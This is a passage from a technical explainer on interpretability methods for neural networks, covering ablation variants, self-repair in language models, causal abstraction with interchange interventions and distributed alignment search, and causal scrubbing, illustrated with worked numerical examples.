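A small example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Let h be +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, and let the loss be squared error. One network outputs h, and another outputs h².

| Ablation | Loss when the output is h | Loss when the output is h² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Resample | 1.5 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0.75 | 0 |

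In the first network, replacing the true value with zero always gives a squared error of 1. Replacing it with the mean, 0.5, gives a squared error of 0.25 three quarters of the time and 2.25 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. A resampled value differs from the true one with probability 3/8, and the squared error is 4 when it does, so the average is 1.5. The mean is optimal because the output is linear. Resampling has twice the average error of the mean, so half of the damage it does is spoofing.

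The second network outputs 1 for every value h normally takes. Resampling h therefore leaves the output unchanged, as does optimal ablation, which can set h to either +1 or −1. Zero ablation and mean ablation set h to values it never normally takes, which changes the output to 0 and 0.25 respectively and makes an unused component look important.

The results also depend on the input distribution. If h is +1 with probability 1/2, the losses in the first network become 1 for zero ablation, 1 for mean, 2 for resample and 1 for optimal. If the probability is 9/10, they are 1, 0.36, 0.72 and 0.36. Zero ablation gives the same loss for all three distributions, even though the component carries less information as its value becomes more predictable. This loss is higher than the resampling loss when the probability is 9/10 and lower in the other two cases.

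### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The standard test case for ablation in a real language model is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ___", and the right answer is "Mary". They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. It gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

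Wang and colleagues explained its behaviour with a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for performance on a task. The circuit has 26 attention heads of seven kinds. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Li and Janson used prompts of this kind to ablate each of the 156 attention heads and blocks of neurons in GPT-2 small. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with random names that were all different. The second column of the table gives the loss gap from optimal ablation as a share of each other method's gap, for the median component. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

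| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

If the excess over the optimal gap is spoofing, then spoofing makes up about 89% of the damage from zero ablation for a typical component, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resampling. The bias also varies across components, which is why zero ablation ranks them so differently.

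The agreement with counterfactual ablation supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is itself a good standard. Li and Janson think it was the best of the earlier methods where a suitable π exists, because its replacements rarely conflict with the rest of the run. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation. Nearly all of that difference must come from the half of the components where the methods agree least.

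Li and Janson also used each method to ablate everything outside a circuit. Among circuits with 1,000 connections between components, the best one under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared better with alternatives under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%, while under the other methods even smaller circuits improved on it by 84–85%. This suggests that the other methods had underrated a good circuit because of spoofing. But the constants used in optimal ablation are themselves trained, and Li and Janson concede that they may bring out mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task.

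A further experiment compared noise with an optimal constant in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing normally adds strong noise to the words that name the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores one part of the network at a time to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. On GPT-2 XL, a larger model, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%. Restoring five attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2% of the drop with noise and 42.6% with the constant. In the middle layers, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Li and Janson trained the constant to make recovery as large as possible, so the higher peak is partly built in. That training does not explain the lower values in the middle layers, which make the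 location of the recall much clearer.

### Practice since 2024

Li and Janson published these results in 2024, and researchers have not settled on their method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation as one way to find circuits, but fits the constant to the correct answers instead of the network's own predictions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, although it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for a network, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

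The choice of intervention can decide whether a circuit appears to work at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used interchange interventions to find circuits, then tested some of them with mean ablation. On a software documentation task, the accuracy of circuits in two models fell to zero, while a circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. The choice seems to matter more when an experiment ablates more connections.

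Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat ablation as a matter of degree. They pair each input x with a partner x′ that has the opposite answer, and place any replacement value v on a scale,

λ = 2(m − v) / (h(x′) − h(x)),

where m is the midpoint between h(x) and h(x′). A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two answers, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In the two-value example, zero ablation has a dose of 0 for every input. Mean ablation has a dose of +0.5 when h is +1 and −0.5 when it is −1, so it weakens the signal on some inputs and reverses it on others. In the language models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, mean ablation was close to neutral on average but not for individual pairs, and pairs whose activations differed little received very large doses. An experimenter who reports "mean ablation" has therefore run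 a different intervention on each input.

### When other components make up for the loss

A component that normally contributes a lot can have a small loss gap even with the ideal replacement value, because other components may compensate when it is disabled.

Later layers can partly compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it prompts that required factual knowledge, ablated one attention layer at a time by resampling, and measured how much every layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed much more than before, and late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered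 it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the reduction in the score.

Dropout trains networks to cope with missing components, but it can't explain the robustness that McGrath and colleagues found, because the model they studied was trained without it. They conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

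In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name mover heads in the IOI circuit and measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong names. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight "backup" heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When they ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original activations, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response compensated for some of the damage.

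Li and Janson thought a network was unlikely to keep many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. The backup heads and the Hydra effect are reasons not to rely on this assumption.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing dormant wakes up. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contribution of directions further downstream. For 68 of 81 directions, the contribution varied reliably with the dose, roughly along a straight line:

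contribution = baseline + γλ.

For 52 of the 68 directions, γ was negative, which means that the direction acts as a counterweight to the upstream signal. The signal suppresses the direction's contribution in the intact network (λ = 1), and an ablation that weakens the signal lets that contribution rise. This does not require any component to detect the ablation. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, which would not happen if a component switched on at some threshold. Most of the evidence comes from a single task, though seven of the ten testable IOI heads showed the same pattern. On either account, ablation understates what the upstream component contributes.

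Ablation can understate a component's importance even if no other component responds to the removal. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for networks whose answer depends on the sign of a sum. For example, suppose two components each contribute −1 on input x and +3 on input x′. The sum on x is −2, so the answer is "no". Removing either component leaves −1, and the answer is still "no". Replacing either one with its value from x′, an interchange intervention, gives +2 and changes the answer to "yes". Both components therefore look dispensable under ablation, even though they look decisive under the interchange intervention. Removal changes the sum by the component's own value, while the swap changes it by the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, and neither quantity limits the size of the other.

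### Overdetermined causes

In the extreme case, an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so testing by removing one rock at a time leads to the conclusion that neither rock broke it.

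The two-value example extends to this case. Suppose two components always have the same value, +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, and the output is their sum, limited to the range from −1 to +1. If a researcher sets one component to zero, the output still equals the other, so the optimal gap for each component alone is 0. The optimal gap for the pair is 0.75.

Resampling one component gives a loss of 0.375, because the two values sometimes conflict and cancel out. By Li and Janson's definition this loss is entirely spoofing, yet it correctly shows that the network uses the component. Minimising spoofing therefore also removes this evidence. Mueller recommends something similar to resampling here. As well as ablating a component when it is active, researchers should insert a high activation when it is inactive and see whether the behaviour appears.

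It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown exact overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Components that promote the same output usually add to one another's effects, so each component's effect can be measured. But Mueller worries that a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case single-component tests would consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

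### Testing components in sets

When components are redundant, the natural response is to ablate several at once. The combined effect of two components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction, which accounts for the whole 0.75 in the capped example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which every subset of two or more components contributes its own interaction term. The effects of ablating components individually therefore don't determine the effect of ablating them together.

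In their experiments on the IOI task, replacing the activations of the 26 circuit heads with those from a prompt with different names lowered the margin by 4.75. Doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name when it isn't.

Only a search through all subsets is guaranteed to find every interaction. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which a researcher could test, 487,344 triples, and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. Optimal ablation adds more computation, because the best constants depend on which other components are ablated and must be refitted for each set.

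A partial search works well if the researcher already knows one of the redundant components. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, then ranked every other head by how much this increased the effect of ablating it. This needs only two measurements for each head, plus two that all heads share. The ranking scored 94.1% at identifying the eight known backups, where chance is 50%, while the best method that examined only the intact network scored 66.5%. They prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until something else is removed. When they first removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the ranking's score fell to about 40%. On a wider range of mechanisms, their ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but weakly, at 0.12 on average.

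Which heads count as backups is open to dispute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. They used activations from other prompts, whereas Gong and colleagues used zeros. They also counted effects that pass through later components as well as direct ones.

In the capped example, a search like that of Gong and colleagues would find neither component, because ablating either one alone has no effect. Testing all pairs would find both, but even a complete set of ablation results can't show how they combine to produce the output. Compare the capped network with one that copies the first component to the output and uses the second only if the first is zero. Philosophers call this preemption: Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken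 it if hers had missed. In both networks, the optimal gap is 0 for each component and 0.75 for the pair. Shapley values, which average a component's effect over all the sets it could be added to, are 0.375 for each component in both networks, even though the second component of the copying network is only a backup. Resampling one component at a time does distinguish the networks, giving 0.375 for each component of the capped network, but 1.5 for the first component of the copying network and 0 for the second.

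## Defining an intervention by a simpler causal model

Resampling distinguished the capped network from the copying network because the two respond differently to a swapped value. If both components are +1 and a researcher overwrites the first with −1, the capped network outputs 0 and the copying network outputs −1. Anyone who knew how each network combines its components could have predicted these outputs.

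Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a network by checking whether it predicts the results of interventions. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, states which parts of the network stand for the model's variables, and intervenes on both the model and the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a general account of this approach in *Causal Abstraction* and use it to compare most of the methods in the field.

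### Causal models and three kinds of intervention

A deterministic causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that computes its variable's value from the values of the others. One variable directly causes another if changing the first alone can change what the second's mechanism returns. The mechanisms therefore determine the causal graph.

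A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are the input values, the activations and the outputs, and its weights determine the mechanisms. A simple causal model of subject-verb agreement has three variables: the subject's grammatical number, the nearby noun's grammatical number and the verb form. The verb's mechanism copies the subject's number regardless of the nearby noun's. Running either model on an input means setting its input variables, which determine all the others if the model has no loops.

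An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, as when a researcher sets a neuron to zero.
- A soft intervention replaces a mechanism with another function, as when a researcher makes a neuron output the average of its inputs.
- An interventional takes the existing mechanism and builds a new one from it, as when a researcher reverses the sign of whatever a neuron would have computed.

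Each kind includes the previous one. Suppose a variable is true when a digit x is greater than 5. A soft intervention can replace this rule with "x is at most 5", and an interventional can negate whatever rule the variable has. Applying either one once produces the same model. Applying the soft intervention again changes nothing, but applying the interventional again restores the original rule.

### Features spread over several neurons

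This difference matters because networks often encode a property along a direction that spans many neurons. Suppose two neurons encode the subject's grammatical number along one direction and the grammatical number of "children" along a perpendicular one. To change only the subject's number, a researcher has to change both neurons but keep what they encode about "children". Setting the neurons to constant values can't do this, because the part to be kept differs between inputs.

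A soft intervention could compute the right values for both neurons, but a second soft intervention, aimed at the number of "children", would replace the same two mechanisms and overwrite the first. An interventional edits the output of the existing mechanisms, so edits along the two directions can be combined.

The trouble with interventionals is that they include every possible way of turning one model into another with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out sets of them that behave like hard interventions, which they call intervention algebras. Two rules characterise these sets:

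- Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order.
- Of two interventions on the same variable, only the later one has any effect.

For example, fixing the tens digit of 472 at 0 gives 402. This behaves like a hard intervention on a variable called "tens digit", but not on the number itself, since the result depends on the other digits. Reversing a neuron's sign breaks the second rule, because doing it twice restores the original value. Adding a steering vector (a fixed vector meant to change the model's behaviour in a particular way) breaks it too, because adding it twice moves the activation twice as far. Setting the activation's coordinate along that vector to a fixed value would satisfy the rule.

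The first rule fails for the two overlapping probes used earlier to illustrate the side effects of INLP. The activation was (2, 1), the subject's score was the first value, and the score for "children" was 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second. Suppose a researcher wants to set the subject's score to 0 and the "children" score to 2, each time moving along that probe's own direction. Setting the subject's score first gives (0.72, 1.96), and setting it second gives (0, 1). Neither result has both intended scores. If the researcher instead uses the two scores as coordinates, setting the first to 0 and keeping the second at 2 gives (0, 2.5), and the order no longer matters.

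Geiger and colleagues define modular features as variables that form an intervention algebra after an invertible change of coordinates, which they call a bijective translation. A rotation is the most common choice, but they also allow nonlinear translations so that the theory does not assume that networks encode everything linearly.

### When a simple model abstracts a network

An alignment assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and ignores the rest. It also includes a function for each group that translates the group's values into values of the simple variable. Together these functions form the alignment map τ. The simple model M is a constructive abstraction of the network N if

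τ(N[i](x)) = M[τ(i)](τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate. N[i](x) is the state of the whole network when it runs on x under i. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get a subtotal, then adds the third. On (1, 3, 5) the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6) the subtotal is 9. If a researcher copies this second subtotal into the first run, the simple model gives 9 + 5 = 14. If part of the network represents the subtotal, making the same swap there should also make the network output 14. The idle unit in the adding network described earlier fails this test because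 overwriting it never changes the answer.

Any alignment is a combination of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into single ones, and merging values that the simple model treats as the same. The last of these is easy to get wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, as half the sum of three units:

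max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂.

They ignore the third unit, merge the first two, and map the merged values to "yes" if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and "no" otherwise. The simple model outputs x₁ for "yes" and x₂ for "no". They present this as a constructive abstraction, and the simple model does match the network on every ordinary run. But on the input (5, 2), the merged units hold (3, 0), which maps to "yes". Copying these values into a run on (1, 2) makes the network output 3, while setting the simple model to "yes" on the same input makes it output 1. The outputs differ because the units also carry the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, which the simple model discards.

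In a small enough case, a researcher can check every intervention. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality, in which the correct output is "true" if the objects are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. The simple model computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to swap one intermediate variable and 531,441 ways to swap both, taking each value from a separate input. The network and the simple model gave the same output in every case.

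### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

All the swaps above are interchange interventions, with a base input b for the run and a source input s for the new value. There are three versions:

- In a simple interchange intervention, the new value comes from an ordinary run on s. A researcher can also use several sources, one for each component.
- In a recursive one, the new value comes from a run that the researcher has already intervened on.
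- In a distributed one, the researcher changes coordinates, swaps some of the new coordinates, and changes back.

Researchers also usually use swaps to construct the alignment map. The map sends the value a component takes on input x to the value the simple model's variable takes on x. It is undefined for values that occur on no input. If a component takes the same value on two inputs for which the simple variable differs, the abstraction fails immediately.

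Exact abstraction is rare in trained networks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs (b, s) from D for which the network N and the causal model M give the same answer on b after the swap from s.

If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing, and IIA is simply how often the network and the simple model agree. A network can therefore have perfect ordinary accuracy and imperfect IIA.

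### A Boolean example

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8.

A positive output means "true". The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the two hidden units hold a rotated copy of the input.

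| Input (p, q) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The simple model has one variable that copies p, another that copies q, and an answer that is true if both are true. Suppose h₁ stands for the copy of p. On input (0, 1), setting h₁ to 1.34 moves the network's output from −1.2 to 0.48, so its answer becomes "true". Setting the copy of p to true in the simple model also changes that model's answer to "true".

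Their apparent agreement is not evidence for the alignment, because h₁ never takes the value 1.34 in the table and the alignment map therefore gives that value no meaning. The 2023 paper uses 1.34 only to explain what an intervention is, and tests the alignment by swapping in a value that h₁ takes on another input. Putting h₁ = 0.60 from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives an output of −0.26, which means "false", although the simple model still predicts "true". Using h₁ = 0.94 from (1, 0) instead gives 0.08, which means "true". The variable p is true in both sources, but the swaps have different results because h₁ also depends on q.

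This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 94%. However, the simple model predicts a changed answer for only four of the pairs, and the network's output matches that prediction for three of them. A researcher who sampled only swaps that should change the answer would report an IIA of 75% for the same alignment.

A distributed interchange intervention removes the failure. It rotates the hidden units back by 20°, which turns (−0.34, 0.94) into (0, 1) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) into (1, 1) for the source. Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, or "true". The rotated coordinates are p and q, and the IIA is 100%. The network therefore has the hypothesised structure, although neither variable is stored in a single neuron.

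### Distributed alignment search

Here the right rotation is obvious from the weights. For a trained network, a researcher has to find it, and distributed alignment search (DAS) does so by gradient descent:

1. Choose a component, such as one layer's activations, and how many dimensions to assign to each variable of the simple model.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations with the current rotation matrix R.
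3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the run continue.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the simple model, and compare its answer with the network's. The cross-entropy between them is the loss.
5. Adjust R to reduce the loss, and repeat with new pairs. The weights of the network and the simple model stay fixed.

Only the directions that the researcher swaps affect the result. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study of how the Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, learns just those directions. If they are the columns of a matrix R, have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the edited activation is

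h̃ = h(b) + R Rᵀ (h(s) − h(b)).

Like DAS, AlterRep changes an activation only along learned directions. It gets those directions from probes, whereas DAS chooses them by how a swap affects the output.

Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested DAS on small networks trained for hierarchical equality. With both equality relations as variables in the causal model, the best alignment DAS found in the first layer had an IIA of 1.00, while the best from a brute-force search over groups of neurons had an IIA of 0.60. In the second and third layers, the best IIAs from DAS were 0.67 and 0.53. These scores were measured on the data used to train the rotations, so they show how well an alignment can fit that data, not how well it generalises.

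They also checked whether a variable that DAS finds is a combination of more basic ones, by searching for further structure inside its subspace. For hierarchical equality, they could not recover the identity of the first object from the subspace for "the first pair is equal" (IIA 0.51), which suggests that the network had computed the relation itself. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But that subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (IIA up to 0.98), so it stored the words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself.

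As a control, they ran DAS on random, untrained networks. DAS could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. With enough dimensions to search, some directions will have the desired effects by chance.

### Where other methods fit

Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that most intervention methods test some simple causal model, even if the people who use them never write one down. Writing the model down shows what a method can establish.

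**Mediation analysis** splits the effect of changing an input from x to x′ into a part that passes through a component and a part that bypasses it. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the network runs on x but the component is set to the value it takes on x′. If this equals the total effect, the component mediates completely, and the simple model is a chain of three variables: input, component, output. The middle variable is the component's raw activation, with each value kept distinct. Complete mediation therefore shows that the input's whole effect on the output passes through the component, but not what the activation represents. It is uninformative for an entire layer that nothing bypasses, because it always holds there.

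**Ablation** corresponds to a collider, a graph in which two variables both point to a third. Here, the input and a switch for ablating the component both point to the output. No variable in this model stands for the property that the component might encode. An ablation can therefore show that the network uses something, but even a perfect result doesn't show how the output depends on its value. Circuit search fits the same graph, with a switch that cuts every connection outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing, which never intervenes on its own simple model, also fits this graph.

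**Concept erasure** also uses the collider, with a switch for whether the researcher has erased the property. The simple model must specify in advance how the output changes on each affected input, and that it stays the same on the others. This turns Harding's requirement that performance degrade "in an expected way" into an explicit prediction. It also separates two standards of success, since an edit such as LEACE can remove everything a linear classifier could use to detect the property, yet fail to change the network's behaviour in the way the collider predicts.

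**Path patching**, a recursive interchange intervention, measures an effect along particular connections, such as from an early attention head to the verb by way of one later head. The researcher runs the network on the base with the early head's value taken from the source, holds selected other components at their base values, and records the later head's output. The researcher then runs the network on the base again, replacing only the later head's output with the recorded value. Because the first run mixes base and source values, the recorded value might not occur on any ordinary input. In that case, an alignment map built from ordinary inputs cannot translate it, a problem that is not apparent from the method's description.

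**Sparse autoencoders** learn to rewrite an activation as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the activation from them. If the reconstruction were perfect, this would be a bijective translation, and a researcher could swap features as DAS swaps rotated coordinates. In practice the reconstruction always has some error, so part of a swap's effect can come from that error. A simple way to check for this is to swap a feature with its value on the same input, which should change nothing. Training also doesn't match features to the causal model's variables, so the researcher still has to find out which feature, if any, corresponds to the subject's number.

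A linear probe can be treated similarly. Its weights span some directions in activation space, and the remaining directions complete a new set of coordinates. Swapping the values along the probe's directions between inputs then tests whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

Activation steering fits the framework if the alignment map translates steering edits instead of swaps. But Geiger and colleagues warn that controlling a network this way does not necessarily reveal how it reasons. Suppose a coordinate is 0 on every input, and the network adds five times its value to the output. Steering the coordinate to 1 raises the output by 5, but swapping its value between inputs changes nothing, because the value is always 0. So the coordinate can be used to control the output even though the network doesn't use it to tell inputs apart. Successful swaps, however, do show how to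 control the output.

### What the researcher has to supply

The framework defines when a simple model matches a network, but it doesn't provide a way to choose which simple model to test. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* notes that researchers typically propose one based on what they already know about the task. If the true mechanism is not among the proposed models, a search can at best find an imperfect match with one of them.

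Researchers also have to decide what kind of alignment map to allow. With ordinary DAS, they fix the component and the number of dimensions in advance, though a variant called boundless DAS learns the number. DAS also restricts the map to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that without any restriction, almost any network can be aligned with almost any simple model.

The third choice is which inputs to swap. The 2025 paper defines causal models, interventions and exact abstraction without using probabilities. The input distribution matters only for approximate abstraction, where the researcher chooses a similarity measure, a distribution over interventions and a way to summarise the results. IIA scores each swap as a match or a mismatch and averages the scores. A researcher could instead report the worst case, and the Boolean network with h₁ standing for p would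 then fail. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high IIA supports an alignment on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) measured how much the distribution over interventions matters. The network classified handwritten digits, and the simple models were smaller networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee swapped each of these units, with probability p, for its value on another image. With p = 0.1, the best smaller network gave the same answer as the original in 99.0% of tests. With p = 0.5, the figure was 68.9%. The confidence intervals quantify the sampling error in each figure, but they do not show which value of p suits the claim.

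An average IIA can also hide which pairs of inputs an alignment works for. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", then used DAS to look for the final answer. At one early site they found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78. They connected two inputs whenever swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer, then looked for densely connected groups. The inputs fell into two groups according to whether "A and B" was true, with high IIA within each group and low IIA between them.

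This happens because the site holds only C, which equals the answer whenever "A and B" is false. It also explains the score. If A, B and C are independent and equally likely to be true or false, a site that holds only C fails only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between base and source. That happens for 3/16 of pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.81. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the simple model as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole formula.

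However, high IIA within a group is not always informative. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so a swap between two such inputs should not change the answer, and an intervention that did nothing would also pass. The same caution applies to their test on Llama-3.1-8B, where they looked for a subspace that encodes the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English whether or not the subspace encodes language.

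## Testing a hypothesis by swaps that should make no difference

Causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once, using only those that should leave the answer unchanged, like the one between two English-speaking cities. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It replaces each activation in the hypothesis with one from an input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and replaces all other activations with ones from random inputs. If the hypothesis leaves out something the behaviour depends on, the network should usually perform worse.

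### The hypothesis and the procedure

A hypothesis has three parts:

- A graph N of the network's computation, which ends in the loss. The researcher can rewrite the network in a convenient form, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as N gives the same result on every input in D.
- A simpler graph M, which is the interpretation.
- A correspondence that pairs each node of M with its own node of N, so that every connection in M also exists in N.

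Causal scrubbing tests only whether the network treats two inputs alike wherever M gives them the same value. Unlike an alignment map, the correspondence does not specify which activation stands for which value.

Redwood Research's example is a network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, D computes whether either is, and component C and the third number don't matter. If so, A's activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. C's activations on any two inputs should be interchangeable.

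The procedure works backwards from the loss:

1. Draw a reference input x from D, and start at the final node.
2. For each component that feeds into the current node and has a counterpart in M, draw a random input that gives the counterpart the same value as the reference does.
3. Make that input the reference for that component, and repeat the procedure on whatever feeds into it, until reaching the network's input.
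4. For the components that feed into the current node but have no counterpart, draw one random input and use their activations on it.
5. Compute each node from the resulting activations. The loss at the end is one sample, and the average over many samples is the scrubbed loss.

Inputs are sampled separately for each path through the network, so a single run can mix many of them. For the largest hypothesis it tested, Redwood Research combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

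### The score, with a worked example

The score is the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original),

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged.

Suppose that in a subject-verb agreement task, component A holds the subject's number and B holds the nearby noun's number, with 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The network gives the plural verb a probability of 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B, which depends mostly on the subject but also on the nearby noun. Let the loss be the probability of the wrong verb form, which is 0.1 when the two nouns have the same number and 0.3 when they differ. The hypothesis is that only the subject's number matters.

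If the reference is "The man with the children", the procedure first draws a sentence for which M gives the same verb form, such as "The girl near the cars". For A, it then draws a sentence whose subject has the same number as "girl", such as "The man with the dog", so A is 0. For B, it can draw any sentence, such as "The men with the dog", so B is also 0. These swaps change the probability of the plural verb from 0.3 to 0.1.

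If singular and plural are equally common for both nouns, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in a scrubbed run, so the scrubbed loss is 0.2. Shuffling the answers gives a loss of 0.5. The original loss depends on how often the two nouns match.

| Sentences in which the nouns' numbers match | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |
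| 20% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 125% |

Every row has the same network and the same hypothesis, which is false because B affects the output. When the nouns usually match, B usually helps, and scrubbing removes that help. In a balanced set of sentences, B helps as often as it hurts, so the changes from scrubbing cancel out and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. When the nouns usually differ, scrubbing B improves the network.

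The zero point of the scale, the loss after shuffling the network's answers, is also unusual. If a network gives probabilities of 99% and 1%, shuffling raises its cross-entropy loss to 3.33 bits, while an even guess gives a loss of only 1 bit. Replacing the network with an even guess would therefore "recover" 70% of the loss. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends this baseline because the aim is to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, but warns that the score is not very meaningful as a fraction.

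### Why resampling, and why expected loss

Researchers who say a component doesn't matter usually mean that the behaviour may depend on the component's typical range of activations, but not on which activation goes with which input. Redwood Research chose resampling because it preserves that range while breaking the link to the input. Inserting huge numbers would test the stronger claim that the rest of the network doesn't use the component at all, but it would break almost any real network.

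The appendix raises three objections to zero and mean ablation:

- They can insert values that the component never normally takes, as in the two-value example.
- Their effect on performance is unpredictable. Suppose a network happens to output larger numbers when an irrelevant component is at its mean. Mean ablation will then look harmful on data where the network already guesses too high, and helpful where it guesses too low.
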